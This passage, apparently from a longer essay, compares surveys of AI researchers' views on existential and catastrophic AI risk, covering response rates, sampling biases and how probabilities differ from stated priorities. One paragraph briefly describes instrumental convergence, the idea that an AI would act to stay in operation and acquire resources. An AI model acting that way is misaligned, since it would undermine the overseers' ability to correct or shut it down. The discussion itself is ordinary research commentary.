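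The researchers who agreed to let AI Impacts publish their names include Selman, Bengio and Hendrycks. All three took the long-term risk seriously. Dietterich, who did not, didn't take part in the survey. Four people are too few to bias a sample of 2,778, but the survey would overstate researchers' concern if the same pattern held more widely.

### Surveys that asked about something else

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They thought that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. In summer 2024 they instead invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. Their stated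 response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

O'Donovan and his colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term, speculative risks. It does correct the impression that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict AI Impacts, because the 3% is a share of people and AI Impacts' 5% is a probability. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and worried more about fake news, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and O'Donovan's team would report that nobody put extinction first.

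*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, a member of the team, lists all the answers. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) add up to 8.4%. The typical concerns of reliability research, which are performance (4.0%), opaque models (3.8%) and security (1.2%), add up to 9.0%. Both totals may count some answers twice, because the team could give an answer up to three labels. The largest cluster, nearly a quarter of the answers, concerned how people would use AI. No single issue dominated, and neither existential risk nor reliability was the field's main concern.

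An earlier survey, from the end of the period when the two traditions were meeting, found something similar. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues received answers from 524 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those they contacted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% wanted AI safety, "broadly defined", to have more priority. The survey also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen issues over the next ten years. Compared with the American public, researchers gave slightly more weight to failures of critical AI systems and the safety of autonomous vehicles, and less to value alignment, defined as keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". One would expect the same order from engineers who judge safety by failures in actual use.

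Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey of 475 researchers, published by AAAI in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. O'Donovan and his colleagues note that 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing general intelligence. These answers concern how AI will develop and what to prioritise, so a person could give both and still fear a catastrophe from some other kind of AI.

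Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also studied priorities, with a panel of 272 international experts. Priorities are a poor guide to beliefs about likelihood, because an expert may rank extinction high for its severity while thinking it very unlikely.

### The closest measure of Dietterich's position

Only one of these surveys asked the same people about both halves of the sceptical position. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students, academics, engineers and safety researchers, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares total 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed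 with both.

On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the groups' averages were:

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |

Academics and people in industry leaned towards agreeing with both statements, much as Dietterich and Horvitz had in 2015. The sample is small and includes only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

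Field also asked about the ideas behind the long-term worry, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the second step of the loss-of-control argument, about staying in operation and acquiring resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms, and Field infers that safety advocates should begin by explaining their concepts. Explaining them might change some minds, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. Dietterich, Horvitz and LeCun all knew the argument and were not persuaded by it, at least at first.

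### Why the surveys cannot isolate reliability researchers

None of these surveys reports the views of reliability researchers as a group. AI Impacts compared academia with industry and one region with another. Field's categories would group a professor of formal verification with academics who have never worked on safety. Verification researchers also publish much of their work at specialist conferences, which AI Impacts did not cover. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had also left out AI ethics conferences.

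Mitchell had ignored her invitation, and she suspected that busy senior people reply less often than junior ones. The 2016 data support her suspicion. Researchers who did not respond had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for those who did, and their papers had about 4,500 citations, compared with 2,700. Established academics of the kind who joined the long-term safety efforts were therefore somewhat under-represented. Among respondents, neither seniority nor citations predicted when they expected AI to outperform people at every task, but Grace and her colleagues did not report whether either was related to fear of catastrophe.
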